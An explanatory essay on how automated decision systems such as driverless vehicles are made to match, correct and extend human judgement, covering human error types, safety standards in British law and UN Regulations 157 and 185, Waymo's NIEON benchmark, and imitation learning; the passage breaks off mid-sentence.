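# Automated systems that decide in a person's place: copying human judgement, correcting its errors and handling unforeseen situations

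## What is asked of a machine that replaces a human decision maker

An automated decision system is a machine that makes and carries out decisions a person used to make, with little or no human intervention. Driverless cars are the best-known kind; others work in hospitals and factories or help to run electricity grids. The people who order such a machine usually want it to decide as the person did, leave out the person's mistakes, and do both in situations nobody planned for. These requests are much harder to meet together than separately, because a record of what a person did does not mark which parts were mistakes.

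*Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) illustrates its argument with a driverless vehicle that carries packages around a factory floor and the yard outside, among people, machines and other vehicles. Suppose it replaces a driver who has worked the same yard for years. By the paper's definition, the vehicle is autonomous if it does five things more or less unaided: it perceives its surroundings, keeps an internal model of them up to date, picks the goals that matter at the moment, plans how to reach them, and adjusts its goals and methods over time. It takes over the driver's decisions when it picks goals and plans. To make those decisions it needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, like the one the driver had but never wrote down.

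Harel and colleagues wanted engineers to be able to show that the vehicle's decisions will be the ones its users would have wanted, even though nobody has yet imagined many of the conditions it will meet. A year earlier, Sifakis (2018) had asked more bluntly, in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, how to build systems that adapt in real time "exactly as humans do". The wish for a machine that drives like a human but without human faults comes mainly from the public case for driverless cars, and neither paper states it explicitly.

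### The driver who slows at an empty crossing

The safety case for self-driving vehicles usually starts from the statistic that a driver's error is the last failure in the chain of events in 94% of crashes, according to *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020). The study sorted crashes from a US national survey by what the driver had got wrong. Only about a third were of a kind that a machine would avoid simply by seeing better and never being incapacitated, as the researchers' employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reported in *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*. Planning and deciding errors, such as speeding and illegal manoeuvres, contributed to about 40%, and a machine that faithfully copied the average driver would also speed. Drivers do some of these things on purpose,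 so what riders want may sometimes conflict with safety, as Insurance Journal's *Autonomous Vehicle Design Should Take Nothing for Granted* (2020) points out.

Speeding breaks a rule that everyone can look up, but most of what a driver does is harder to classify. Suppose the yard driver slows down at one pedestrian crossing on every trip, even when it is empty. She may be cautious, because people step out from behind the parked trailers there and she thinks the safety is worth losing a few seconds. She may mistakenly believe that the site rules require it. Or she may do it only out of habit, because the crossing used to lead to a canteen that has since moved.

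A driver may slow at a crossing out of caution, out of habit or because she is mistaken about the rules, and the recordings look the same in all three cases. A vehicle that is supposed to copy her decisions and correct her errors should keep the slowing if she is cautious and drop it if she is mistaken. If it is habit, the answer probably depends on whether she would defend the habit when someone pointed it out. The reason also matters when the road changes. If a contractor fences off the crossing and paints a temporary one forty metres further on, the cautious driver slows at the new crossing, the habitual driver slows at the old one, and the mistaken driver does whatever she thinks the rules require at temporary crossings. Engineers therefore cannot extend her behaviour to the new layout by copying alone, because they first need to know why she slowed at the old crossing.

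### Kinds of human error

Leaving out human errors involves several different jobs, because people go wrong in different ways. The psychologist Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, classified errors by starting from what the person intended. If the plan was fine but the action did not follow it, the error is a slip, such as a doctor writing 5 milligrams for 0.5, or a lapse, such as a nurse forgetting a dose until it is late. If the action went as planned but the plan was inadequate, Reason called the error a mistake.

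Slips come with skill, because a skilled person carries out familiar actions without attending to them. By Reason's count, around 40% of absent-minded slips happen when a strong habit intrudes on a task that called for something else. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker under a low railway bridge, which sheared off the top deck and killed six people. He normally drove that route in a single-decker, and told the inquest that the double-decker "was not in my mind". A machine trained on recordings of his earlier trips, all of them correct, would have gone under the bridge too if it had not learned that the height of the bus mattered.

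Mistakes have more varied sources. One is ignorance. In Reason's example, a junior doctor does not reduce a drug dose for a patient with kidney disease because he does not know that he should. Another is bias, a systematic departure from what a person's own aims and information call for. A yard driver who always underestimates her stopping distance with a full load is biased in this sense, because she does not want to stop late. Reason traced many errors to the mind's tendency to fall back on frequent and familiar responses when information is incomplete. He thought this quite sensible for someone forced to guess, so not every bias should be treated as stupidity.

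Human judgement is also subject to noise, which is random variation in a person's judgements of the same case. The driver may take the gap between two parked trailers on Monday but go round on Thursday, even though the gap, load and light are the same. Reason insists that errors are not random, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) repeats this view in its guidance on human failure. They mean that errors take recurrent forms in recognisable circumstances, so managers can anticipate them. One person's judgement of a gap can still vary a good deal, so the conflict between their view and the idea of noise is mostly a matter of wording.

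Some of these errors are easier to find in a record of decisions than others. A slip may stand out as an odd event and noise as scatter around a typical choice, at least if the same case comes up often enough. Bias and ignorance can leave no visible trace, because they shift every decision in the same direction and the record looks consistent. Finding them requires some outside knowledge of what the driver wanted or what the facts were.

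The HSE also describes violations, which fit the three requests badly. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually well meant and aimed at getting the job done. If the driver rolls through a stop sign to speed up an urgent delivery, she has made no error in the HSE's sense, because she did what she intended. Whether the vehicle should copy her depends on whose aims count, which we can't determine by studying her errors.

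### Why people err more when a situation is new

Asking a machine to handle unforeseen situations raises its own difficulty, which the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen helps to explain. His paper *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) distinguished three levels at which people control their actions.

Skill-based action, such as steering round a familiar corner, runs smoothly and without conscious attention, and people generally cannot describe how they do it or what information they use. In rule-based action, a person follows a stored rule or procedure that combines such routines in sequence, such as waiting behind the line if the light over the loading bay is red. People can usually report these rules, although they may never think about the goal behind a rule while following it. Knowledge-based action begins when no stored rule fits the situation. The person has to make the goal explicit,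 form a plan, and test it by trial and error or against a mental model of how things work.

The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant described being stuck between levels when they testified to Congress about the accident there. One explained that he had interpreted his gauges using the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents the designers had foreseen. Another recalled that the team kept trying to work out which procedure to follow, though no one had written one for what was happening. Rasmussen took this as evidence of how hard people find it to stop searching for a rule that doesn't exist. Once they do stop, they have to reason through interconnected causes while holding only a few elements in mind at a time, and they are little inclined to go back and try another line of thought.

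So people make more errors in unfamiliar situations. Reason thought errors "certain" when a situation is novel and people are unsure what they are doing. The HSE observes that people in that position often apply rules they remember from similar situations, which may be wrong for this one. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) gives figures for the effect. HEART is a method that risk analysts use to estimate how likely a person is to fail at a task. In the worst case, it multiplies that likelihood by about 17 for unfamiliarity with the task, about 11 for time pressure and about 1.4 for boredom. Bell and Williams relied partly on expert judgement to set these multipliers, and they were more confident of the ranking, which is what matters here, than of the sizes.

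The yard's engineers cannot get the driver's full policy by interviewing her, because much of it belongs to the one of Rasmussen's levels that she can't describe. Recording her helps with that part, but it helps least with knowledge-based decisions, where there are few examples to record and her decisions are least worth copying.

People can still be good guides when something unexpected happens, because a situation that a machine's specification, training examples and tests all failed to cover may be familiar to a human driver. Harel and colleagues listed things that human drivers handle routinely and machines did not: spoken or signalled police instructions, badly marked diversions, and a passenger who urgently wants to get out where there is no safe place to stop. Their *Creating a Foundation for Next-Generation Autonomous Systems* (2021) added passengers' medical emergencies and people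 who abuse the vehicle. Similarly, a vehicle's designers may never have thought of a foreman shouting "use the ramp behind building C", though the driver has heard such instructions many times. Marron, Limonad and colleagues argued in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2020) that some such gaps will always remain, if only because people keep inventing things and separate oddities can happen at the same time. The driver is a good model for handling situations that are new only to the machine, but a much weaker one for those that are also new to her.

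### Specification, verification and validation

Engineers who build such a system need to write a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do, and then check that the system meets it. Harel and colleagues showed how hard it is to write even a simple specification, using the example of an employer who wants, for the first time, to replace a cleaner with a robot. The employer could specify where and how to sweep, what kinds of dust and hair to remove and from which places, or what state the floors and shelves should be in afterwards.

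None of these is obviously right, and each can cause problems. A robot that follows the sweeping instructions exactly can leave a sticky patch. One that only has to produce clear shelves might throw away what was on them. The employer would also have to cover moving small objects, unplugging devices that are in the way and the risk of breaking something, all of which she probably never mentioned to the human cleaner.

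Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. Sifakis defined it as a process that gives conclusive evidence that a system is correct "with respect to a given property", and he separated it from testing because it aims to be exhaustive. The evidence covers only the property specified. If the employer specified the sweeping, engineers could in principle prove that the robot sweeps every square metre twice, but this would prove nothing about the sticky patch. For driving, even stating the properties is hard. Sifakis reproduced a list of 28 abilities that a Californian research project had proposed for self-driving cars, among them making "appropriate right-of-way decisions". Breaking these down into formal properties that can be checked seemed to him an insurmountable problem.

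Validation is checking that a system does what people wanted, including what they never wrote down. It can fail even where verification succeeds. Harel and colleagues gave the example of an automated vehicle or golf cart that may repeat its path so precisely that it wears out the grass, even though it reaches its destination, hits nobody and obeys the traffic rules. People discover that they wanted an undamaged lawn only when they see the damage, and then they may ask for a new requirement, such as randomised paths. A human driver would presumably have varied her path enough to spread the wear. If so, engineers who removed that variation as noise would have introduced a fault that the human driver did not have.

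### Three gaps, and whether better machine learning would close them

Harel and colleagues identified three gaps between what engineers could do and what trustworthy systems of this kind would need. The gap in specifying what a system should do is widest where goals compete. In *Autonomics*, the journal version of the paper, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2020) described a chemical plant whose owner would like the delivery vehicle to carefully run a stop sign when a delivery is very urgent. The manufacturer may have programmed it to always obey the law, to limit its own liability. Harel and colleagues recommended starting by giving goals weights and priorities, but they doubted that anyone could prescribe in advance what the vehicle should do in each such case.

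Simulation and analysis are incomplete because a real yard contains many things that can affect one another in many ways. Watching the vehicle's behaviour is not enough either. If it drives neatly between two posts set barely wider apart than its own body, it may have judged the space correctly, or it may have misclassified a post. An observer can't tell which unless the test also shows what the vehicle perceived.

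The remaining gap is in combining hand-written rules with behaviour trained from examples. The rule "Brake if there is a stationary obstacle and the stopping time is under one second" is easy to program. It is much less clear how to build that rule into a network that has learned to avoid collisions from examples, or how to confirm that the network contains it. Rules could keep the vehicle in lane on a clean, marked road, and a trained component might do better on sand, but the system would then need a way to decide which kind of road it is on. Sifakis and Harel, in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, later argued for such hybrids on the ground that the problem is too complex for hand-built models, while systems trained from end to end are not trustworthy enough.

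The 2019 paper's boldest claim is that many of these challenges would remain even if researchers solved all of machine learning's own open problems, including accuracy, explainability and proofs of correctness. The claim is stronger for some gaps than for others. It is weakest for combining methods, where the paper sets aside the open problems of neural networks, such as explaining and verifying them, but then lists explanation and verification among the obstacles to integration. Solving those problems would probably close a fair part of that gap. The claim holds only partly for simulation, because better tools would reveal what the vehicle perceived at the posts, but engineers would still have to think of putting posts there or find a tool that would add them.

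The claim looks right for specification. A learning system could predict perfectly what the plant owner and the manufacturer would each want at the stop sign, but someone would still have to decide which of them it should obey.

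## Which human the system should match

Even if the plant owner and the manufacturer agree on what the vehicle should do at a stop sign, they can't tell whether it drives "as a human would", because people drive differently from one another and the same person drives differently at the end of a night shift. The request has a clear meaning only once someone has chosen a reference human, the real or idealised person whose decisions the system should match. Whether the vehicle does better or worse than a human can depend on which reference human is chosen.

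### Candidates for the reference human

Figures are easiest to get for the average driver, because insurers and road authorities already count crashes. Walford (2026), in *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans*, reported the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's finding that the driverless taxis of the American company Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. But the average includes people who drive drunk or while reading their phones, so beating it is less impressive than it sounds. It also gives engineers little guidance, since they can't work out from a population's crash rate how fast a car should approach a particular crossing.

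A careful and competent driver has the necessary skills and consistently uses them. Most people can describe some of what such a driver does, but nobody has crash records for such drivers as a group, because no one has sorted real drivers into those who qualify and those who don't.

Engineers could match the system to the yard driver herself. They can record her, question her and ask what she would do in new cases, and she knows where people step out from behind trailers. But the system would also copy her mistakes, and an equally good driver might disagree with her. Matching a named expert makes more sense where experts don't agree on a correct answer, as when medics decide which casualty to treat first. The Dutch vehicle authority sets a level of expertise instead of naming an expert. According to the British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), the authority defines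 a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the national training programme for driving examiners.

A panel of drivers would make the standard less dependent on one person's quirks, but its members will sometimes disagree. If half of them would pass a parked trailer on the left and half on the right, averaging their steering would send the car into the trailer. Whoever appoints the panel therefore also has to choose a voting rule.

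Finally, engineers could start from a real driver and remove her lapses, so that she is never tired, drunk or looking at her phone. Nobody drives like this all the time, so engineers would have to model the reference human. This idealises her only modestly, because it leaves her beliefs and aims unchanged. Engineers could go further and work out what she would want if she knew more and had thought it over.

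### Why match a human at all

One reason is that other people have to predict what the vehicle will do. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, describes the drivers who best avoid starting conflicts as those who behave as other road users expect. A forklift operator who has watched drivers approach the loading bay for years has a good idea of when they will give way. A vehicle that follows a cleverer rule may be safe on its own and still cause a collision by surprising him.

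Another reason to use the "careful and competent" standard is that British law already uses it to judge whether a person is driving safely, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) notes. If it also applies to machines, lawmakers don't have to invent a new standard, and crash victims can expect the same care from the driver, whether human or machine.

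Matching a good human is also practical because nobody has a better specification. Sifakis thought breaking good driving down into formal properties was an insurmountable problem. Using a good driver as the standard avoids having to list everything she does.

These reasons support matching different humans. People predict a vehicle's behaviour from the drivers they usually meet, so predictability favours something close to the typical driver, including some of her bad habits. If everyone in the yard rolls through the stop line, a vehicle that stops completely may be hit from behind. The legal argument favours the careful driver, who stops. Predictability also may not require copying a human. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) proposes using models of surprise, the violation of a road user's expectations, to measure predictability both in testing and in the vehicle itself. Developers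 could then look for driving that causes little surprise, whether or not any person drives that way.

The main objection to human standards is that machines sense their surroundings differently from people and fail in different ways. A vehicle with sensors on every side can monitor a driver's blind spots continuously, without lapses in attention. Holding it to what a person could do may excuse crashes that it could have avoided. But it may also misread a post as empty space or lose a sensor to mud, and a standard based on what a careful person would do is little help in judging those failures.

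The objection seems right, but it is only an argument against using a human standard alone. A human standard can set the minimum for tasks that people and machines share, while designers write separate requirements for faults specific to machines. The British and international rules for driverless vehicles mostly take this approach.

### The choice in British law

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission compared three safety standards for self-driving vehicles in their joint report of January 2022. Under option A, a vehicle would have to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under option B, it would have to be as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. Option C required only that it be safer overall than the average human driver.

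The options differ in what they measure as well as in how strict they are. Option C is based on totals, so a fleet could meet it while hitting more cyclists than human drivers do, if it protected its own passengers well enough. Option B is based on fault, so a vehicle could meet it without trying to avoid crashes caused by other people's mistakes. Option A is based on how the vehicle drives, which can include both whether it causes danger and how it responds to danger.

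Everyone who responded to the commissions agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else, and some thought all three options were too low. The commissions therefore recommended requiring the government to publish a standard, and left ministers to choose it.

Parliament narrowed the choice in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, ministers must write a statement of safety principles which aims to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that the roads of Great Britain are safer than they would have been without them. Either aim can be met without the other. A vehicle that meets the first should make the roads safer if it replaces an average driver, but might make no difference or make them less safe if it replaces a very careful one, as the yard driver may be.

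Before the Act, when the previous government proposed holding self-driving vehicles to this standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against, according to *Automated vehicles*. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions. Respondents to a further call for evidence in 2025 were similarly divided. Critics called the standard unambitious for machines with such capabilities, while supporters thought it fairly balanced safety with getting the vehicles onto the road soon.

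On 17 June 2026 the government published a draft statement that sets the minimum standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers. The government mainly argued that nobody had defined a higher standard that could be measured, and that going beyond the international rules would delay vehicles that could save lives.

The first argument is weak, because the call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either. Respondents listed many of the same behaviours for both standards. The argument about delay is better, but its strength depends on how much extra testing a higher standard would need. The government also cited a survey by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support.

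No definition of a careful driver was available, so the officials who wrote the draft described her by what she does. They grouped the behaviours people had named into five themes: controlling the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, following traffic rules, dealing well with other road users, and adjusting to the road's condition.

They drew up ten principles from these themes and from some needs specific to machines. A self-driving vehicle should, for example, respond to hazards proactively, behave in a way that others understand, and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to one group of road users, as a fleet would if it hit more cyclists. Two of the principles apply only to machines. The vehicle should operate only within the limits of its design, and its designers should take account of the territory where it will drive.

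The draft also states that when developers compare a vehicle with human drivers, or use data from them, those drivers should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obey the traffic rules. This removes several of the worst influences from the data but not poor judgement, since a sober and attentive driver who obeys every rule can still misjudge a gap.

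On public roads, the principles support the manufacturer's position over the plant owner's, because the vehicle should obey traffic law however urgent the delivery. The draft does not rank the principles, so it does not resolve harder cases in which they conflict. For example, a careful driver might cross a solid white line to give a wobbling cyclist more room.

Some people had suggested a numerical target instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The government rejected this because self-driving vehicles will not cover enough miles in Britain in the near future to show whether they meet such a target. Crash figures also arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a vehicle onto the road. A standard based on behaviour relies on the assumption that vehicles that drive carefully will crash less. This is plausible, but testing behaviour alone can't confirm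 it.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, an industry body for transport technology, supported the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government does not appear to have published its response by early December. The final statement should go to Parliament for approval in 2027, according to the minister's announcement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026).

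### UN Regulation 185

UN Regulation 185 contains the international rules that the British government wanted to match. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted it on 24 June 2026, with support from China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, among others. The regulation requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, which is close to the British wording.

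Under the treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the regulation enters into force after six months, at about the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date roughly one month after adoption, while the European suppliers' association, in CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), expected late 2026 or early 2027. An earlier regulation on lane keeping also took six months, from notice on 22 July 2020 to entry into force on 22 January 2021, according to the treaty record of the United Nations.

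Regulation 185 contains few fixed tests of whether a system matches the careful driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained during the drafting that the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented case for safety and later monitoring than on strict pass marks. Much therefore depends on how manufacturers and approval authorities picture the careful driver. The older lane-keeping regulation, number 157, includes two attempts to describe this driver with a formula.

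### The careful driver as a formula

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. Its annex, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe, gives two models of a competent and careful driver. Regulators can use them to identify the crashes such a driver could have prevented, all of which the automated system must avoid. According to the annex, the system may also prevent some of the others, so the human driver is meant as a minimum.

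The models cover three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead swerves away to reveal a slower one, or the car ahead brakes hard. In the first model, a driver begins to notice a cut-in when the other car strays more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. She takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. Her braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g (about 7.6 metres per second squared). She brakes only if she would otherwise reach the other car within two seconds, and she never steers.

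These figures give a stopping distance for any speed. If v is the speed, r the delay before braking, b the time the braking takes to build up and a the full braking force per unit of mass (the deceleration), then the vehicle travels

distance = v × r + (v × b − a × b² / 6) + (v − a × b / 2)² / (2 × a)

The three parts of the stopping distance are the distances covered before braking starts, while the braking builds up, and at full braking. Suppose the delivery vehicle is doing 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h, on the plant's access road when a crate falls off a lorry ahead and lies still. With the first model's figures, the vehicle covers 11.5 metres before the brakes come on, about 5.5 metres while they build up and about 3.9 metres at full braking, or about 21 metres in all. If the crate lands 19 metres away, the model driver hits it at about 20 km/h, and a regulator who used her as the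 standard would class the crash as unpreventable.

More than half of the distance comes from the assumed reaction time rather than the braking, and each extra tenth of a second adds a metre.

The second model describes a driver who anticipates. She compares the time the other car needs to reach her lane with the time she needs to get past it, and considers braking only if the two cars could meet. She then compares the gap with a safe distance, which the regulation defines as

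safe distance = v × r + v² / (2 × c) − w² / (2 × m) + s

Here v is her speed and w the other car's, r is her reaction time, c is how hard she can comfortably brake, m is the hardest the other car can brake, and s is the gap she wants left when both have stopped. The other car's stopping distance reduces the gap she needs, because that car also moves forward while it stops. If the gap is longer than the safe distance, she does nothing. As it shrinks below that distance, she brakes gradually harder, and she goes beyond comfortable braking only if a crash is close.

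Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models against real drivers. They took 38 near-crashes from a large American study that had filmed volunteers in their own cars. In each, another car had cut in and the driver had braked in time. They rebuilt each event in simulation, removed the driver's braking and let each model respond instead. With no response, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

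The first model braked later than the real drivers in 27 of the 34 events where it reacted, typically by half a second, and it crashed three times. The second never crashed, but it braked earlier than the real drivers in 28 of the 38 events, typically by 0.7 seconds, and once braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

People react faster when a danger is more urgent, but the first model uses the same 1.15-second delay however sharply the other car moves. In that time, a car drifting sideways at 0.5 metres per second moves about 0.6 metres, while one swerving at 1.5 metres per second moves about 1.7 metres and may be well into the lane. In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast.

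The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers chose near-crashes, in which the human driver had avoided a crash. This probably matters little, since crashes made up less than half a percent of the cut-ins in their original sample. The volunteers were mostly under 35 and, in the researchers' view, no better than average at driving, so a model of a careful and competent driver should have done at least as well.

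If the model driver used as the benchmark reacts too slowly, regulators excuse crashes that an ordinary person would have avoided. If it brakes too readily, they may fail a system for a crash that no careful person could have prevented, because the model had already braked at a harmless wobble seconds earlier.

### Waymo's always attentive driver

Waymo built its reference human by removing lapses. The result, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), is a driver who is sober, awake and always looking at the danger. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that no such driver exists, because everyone looks away from the road sometimes. They still consider this driver a fair standard because, in their view, reasonable driving means being attentive and unimpaired.

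A driver's reaction time depends on the situation. In the model built by Waymo's researchers, the driver starts with an expectation, such as that the car ahead will keep moving, and abandons it as surprising evidence builds up. The researchers mark when the evidence begins and when it becomes unmistakable, then use data from real crashes and near-crashes to predict when a person would respond. When the evidence builds up faster, the predicted response comes sooner. This avoids the fixed delay that made the first UN model fail.

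Her deceleration rises at 30 metres per second cubed to a maximum of 8.3 metres per second squared in just under 0.3 seconds. She can also swerve while braking. The table compares her with the two UN models.

| Model | Delay before braking | Hardest braking | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157, first model | 1.15 seconds, always | 7.6 m/s², reached in 0.6 seconds | None |
| Regulation 157, second model | Depends on the predicted risk | 6 m/s² | None |
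| NIEON | Depends on how fast the danger becomes clear | 8.3 m/s², reached in about 0.3 seconds | Swerves left or right |

If NIEON took the same 1.15 seconds as the first UN model to react to the fallen crate, it would stop in about 18.9 metres and miss the crate by about ten centimetres. A small difference in braking therefore makes the crash preventable by NIEON's standard but not by the first UN model's.

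Scanlon and colleagues compared NIEON with Waymo's system on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records. The researchers then put a simulated Waymo car in the place of one of the drivers, and found 16 cases in which someone else had done something unexpected and the car had to brake or swerve hard.

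For each of the 16 crashes, the researchers ran NIEON from the same position and speed as the Waymo car. They tried braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and kept the best result. The Waymo system prevented 12 of the crashes and NIEON prevented 10. Compared with the original crashes, the Waymo system cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON cut it by 84%. The risk was lower with the Waymo system than with NIEON in every case.

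Some of the study's choices favoured NIEON, the human model. A real driver has to pick a direction without knowing how it will end, while NIEON always got the best of the three results. The researchers also gave the Waymo system unusually long computing delays. Still, the difference was only two crashes out of 16, and Waymo employees built both NIEON and the car. The study is better evidence that the system reacts well in emergencies than that it outperforms an attentive person by any particular margin.

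Waymo also uses NIEON as a pass mark before it puts new software on the road without a driver. According to Kusano and colleagues, the software must do about as well as NIEON or better across each group of related scenarios, though not in every single variation. The tests leave out sensor failures, which Waymo checks by other methods. They also can't compare the software with NIEON in a situation that nobody has thought of, because the researchers must write down, for each type of scenario, what the NIEON driver expects at first and what would change that expectation.

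### What happens before the emergency

The larger omission is everything a driver does before the danger appears. The NIEON model starts from the Waymo car's position and speed, which already reflect how cautiously or hastily the car has been driven. Scanlon and colleagues chose this starting point to compare emergency reactions alone. Much of Waymo's safety seems to come from earlier decisions. Waymo said in *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) that its system had prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions in its earlier simulations without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down to let another car turn.

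In January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. First responders reported no injuries. The taxi had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that, in the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

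That may well be true of a driver who was already doing 17 mph. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby (Education Week, 2026), and a careful driver might have slowed down before anyone ran out. A driver who approached at 10 mph could not have hit the child at 14 mph. The US road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the taxi had shown appropriate caution in such a place, according to HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe*.

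NIEON covers mainly one part of one of the five British themes, reacting to hazards. The same theme includes anticipating hazards, which the second UN model covers a little, for cars on a motorway. Engineers could use these models to test how the delivery vehicle brakes when someone steps out from behind a trailer. To decide whether it should already have slowed down at the empty crossing, they need to know how good drivers approach such places, which they usually learn from recordings of people driving.

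## Copying a person's decisions from examples

Imitation learning trains a system to predict and repeat a person's actions from recorded examples. For instance, engineers can use recordings of a yard driver to train a model to approach a crossing as she does, without first working out what makes her approach good. The method suits tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to score. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the example of a robot grasping an object. A person can demonstrate a grasp in seconds but would struggle to write a formula that defines success.

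### From recordings to a policy

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. Engineers fit the driver's truck with cameras and, several times a second, log an example that pairs the situation (the images, the speed, the load) with what she does with the wheel and pedals. They then choose a type of neural network and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts her actions as well as it can. They test it on trips they kept out of the training. If it does well, they let it drive the vehicle by predicting what she would do in the current situation and doing that.

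The usual score during training is the logarithmic loss. For each recorded moment, the network gives a probability to every possible action. Its penalty is log(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the action the driver took. The penalty is 0.01 if the network rated that action 99% likely, and 4.6 if it rated it 1% likely. Over many examples, the network scores best when its probabilities match how often the driver takes each action. If the driver brakes late on one approach in ten, the best copy gives late braking a probability of 10%. The score doesn't depend on whether braking late was a good idea, so Foster and colleagues let the "expert" be any policy, good or bad.

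### Why small errors grow

A vehicle's actions affect what it sees next, whereas a network that sorts photographs can get one wrong without changing the next. Suppose the copy turns slightly too far right as it leaves the loading bay. The driver never got that close to the wall, so the recordings don't show what to do there. The copy's next prediction is therefore more likely to be wrong, and may take the vehicle even closer to the wall.

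Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. A trip has T steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the chance that the copy chooses a different action from the person, averaged over the situations that the person meets. Then

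expected cost of the copy ≤ expected cost of the person + T² × ε

On a trip of T = 100 steps with an error rate of ε = 0.001 per step, the chance that the copy goes wrong is at most T × ε = 0.1. In the worst case, it goes wrong at the first step and never recovers, which adds a penalty of 1 at each of the 100 steps. The expected extra penalty is therefore at most 0.1 × 100 = 10, or T² × ε. With 100 unrelated photographs instead of 100 steps, the expected number of errors would be 0.1. Doubling the number of photographs would double the expected errors, while doubling the length of the trip quadruples the bound for the vehicle.

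Real cases can come fairly close to the worst case. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. After one error, its predictions stay wrong until a second error happens to correct them. With the same numbers, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 mistakes.

Most driving errors are less serious than this, because a driver who drifts a little can steer back. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most u × T × ε. If u is 2, the bound for the 100-step trip falls from 10 to 0.2. For this bound, however, ε has to be the error rate in the situations the copy gets into, and recordings of the driver contain few of those.

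### Asking the person about the copy's own situations

Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Engineers train a first copy on the driver's recordings, let it drive, and log the situations it reaches. They ask her what she would have done in each, add her answers to all the earlier examples, and train a new copy on the whole collection. They then repeat the process with the new copy. After several rounds, the collection includes the situations the copies tend to reach, along with what she would do in them.

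One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game whose track floated in space, so the kart could fall off. A person demonstrated the steering. Plain copying did not improve as the person recorded more laps, because the laps were similar and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart had stopped falling off entirely after 15 rounds of about a thousand examples each. In a Super Mario game, where the expert was a planning program, the plain copy kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the copy had no examples of standing right next to one. The copies trained with DAgger also got stuck at first, but then learned from the expert's answers how to get out.

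*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes DAgger as still a standard method in robotics. It would be awkward to use in the yard. Someone would have to let a half-trained vehicle drive, either in simulation or with a person ready to brake. The driver would then have to judge from a video how far she would have turned the wheel, without feeling the vehicle respond. Some of the questions would concern positions she would never have got herself into. She has no practised routine for these, so her answers would probably be less reliable than her driving.

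### When the quadratic growth disappears

Researchers long saw the T² in the bound as a reason to prefer methods like DAgger, but Foster and colleagues showed that plain behaviour cloning can avoid the T² under certain conditions.

Their argument counts trips instead of steps. Let q be the chance that the copy does something different from the person anywhere on a trip. Until the first difference the two trips are identical, so q is the same whichever of them is driving. Trips without a difference cost nothing extra and the others cost at most T extra, so the expected extra cost is at most T × q. In the example above, q could be as high as 0.1, which gives 10 again. What remains is to find out how many recorded trips it takes to make q small. Foster and colleagues proved that, with the logarithmic loss, this number need not grow with the length of the trip. Their guarantee is

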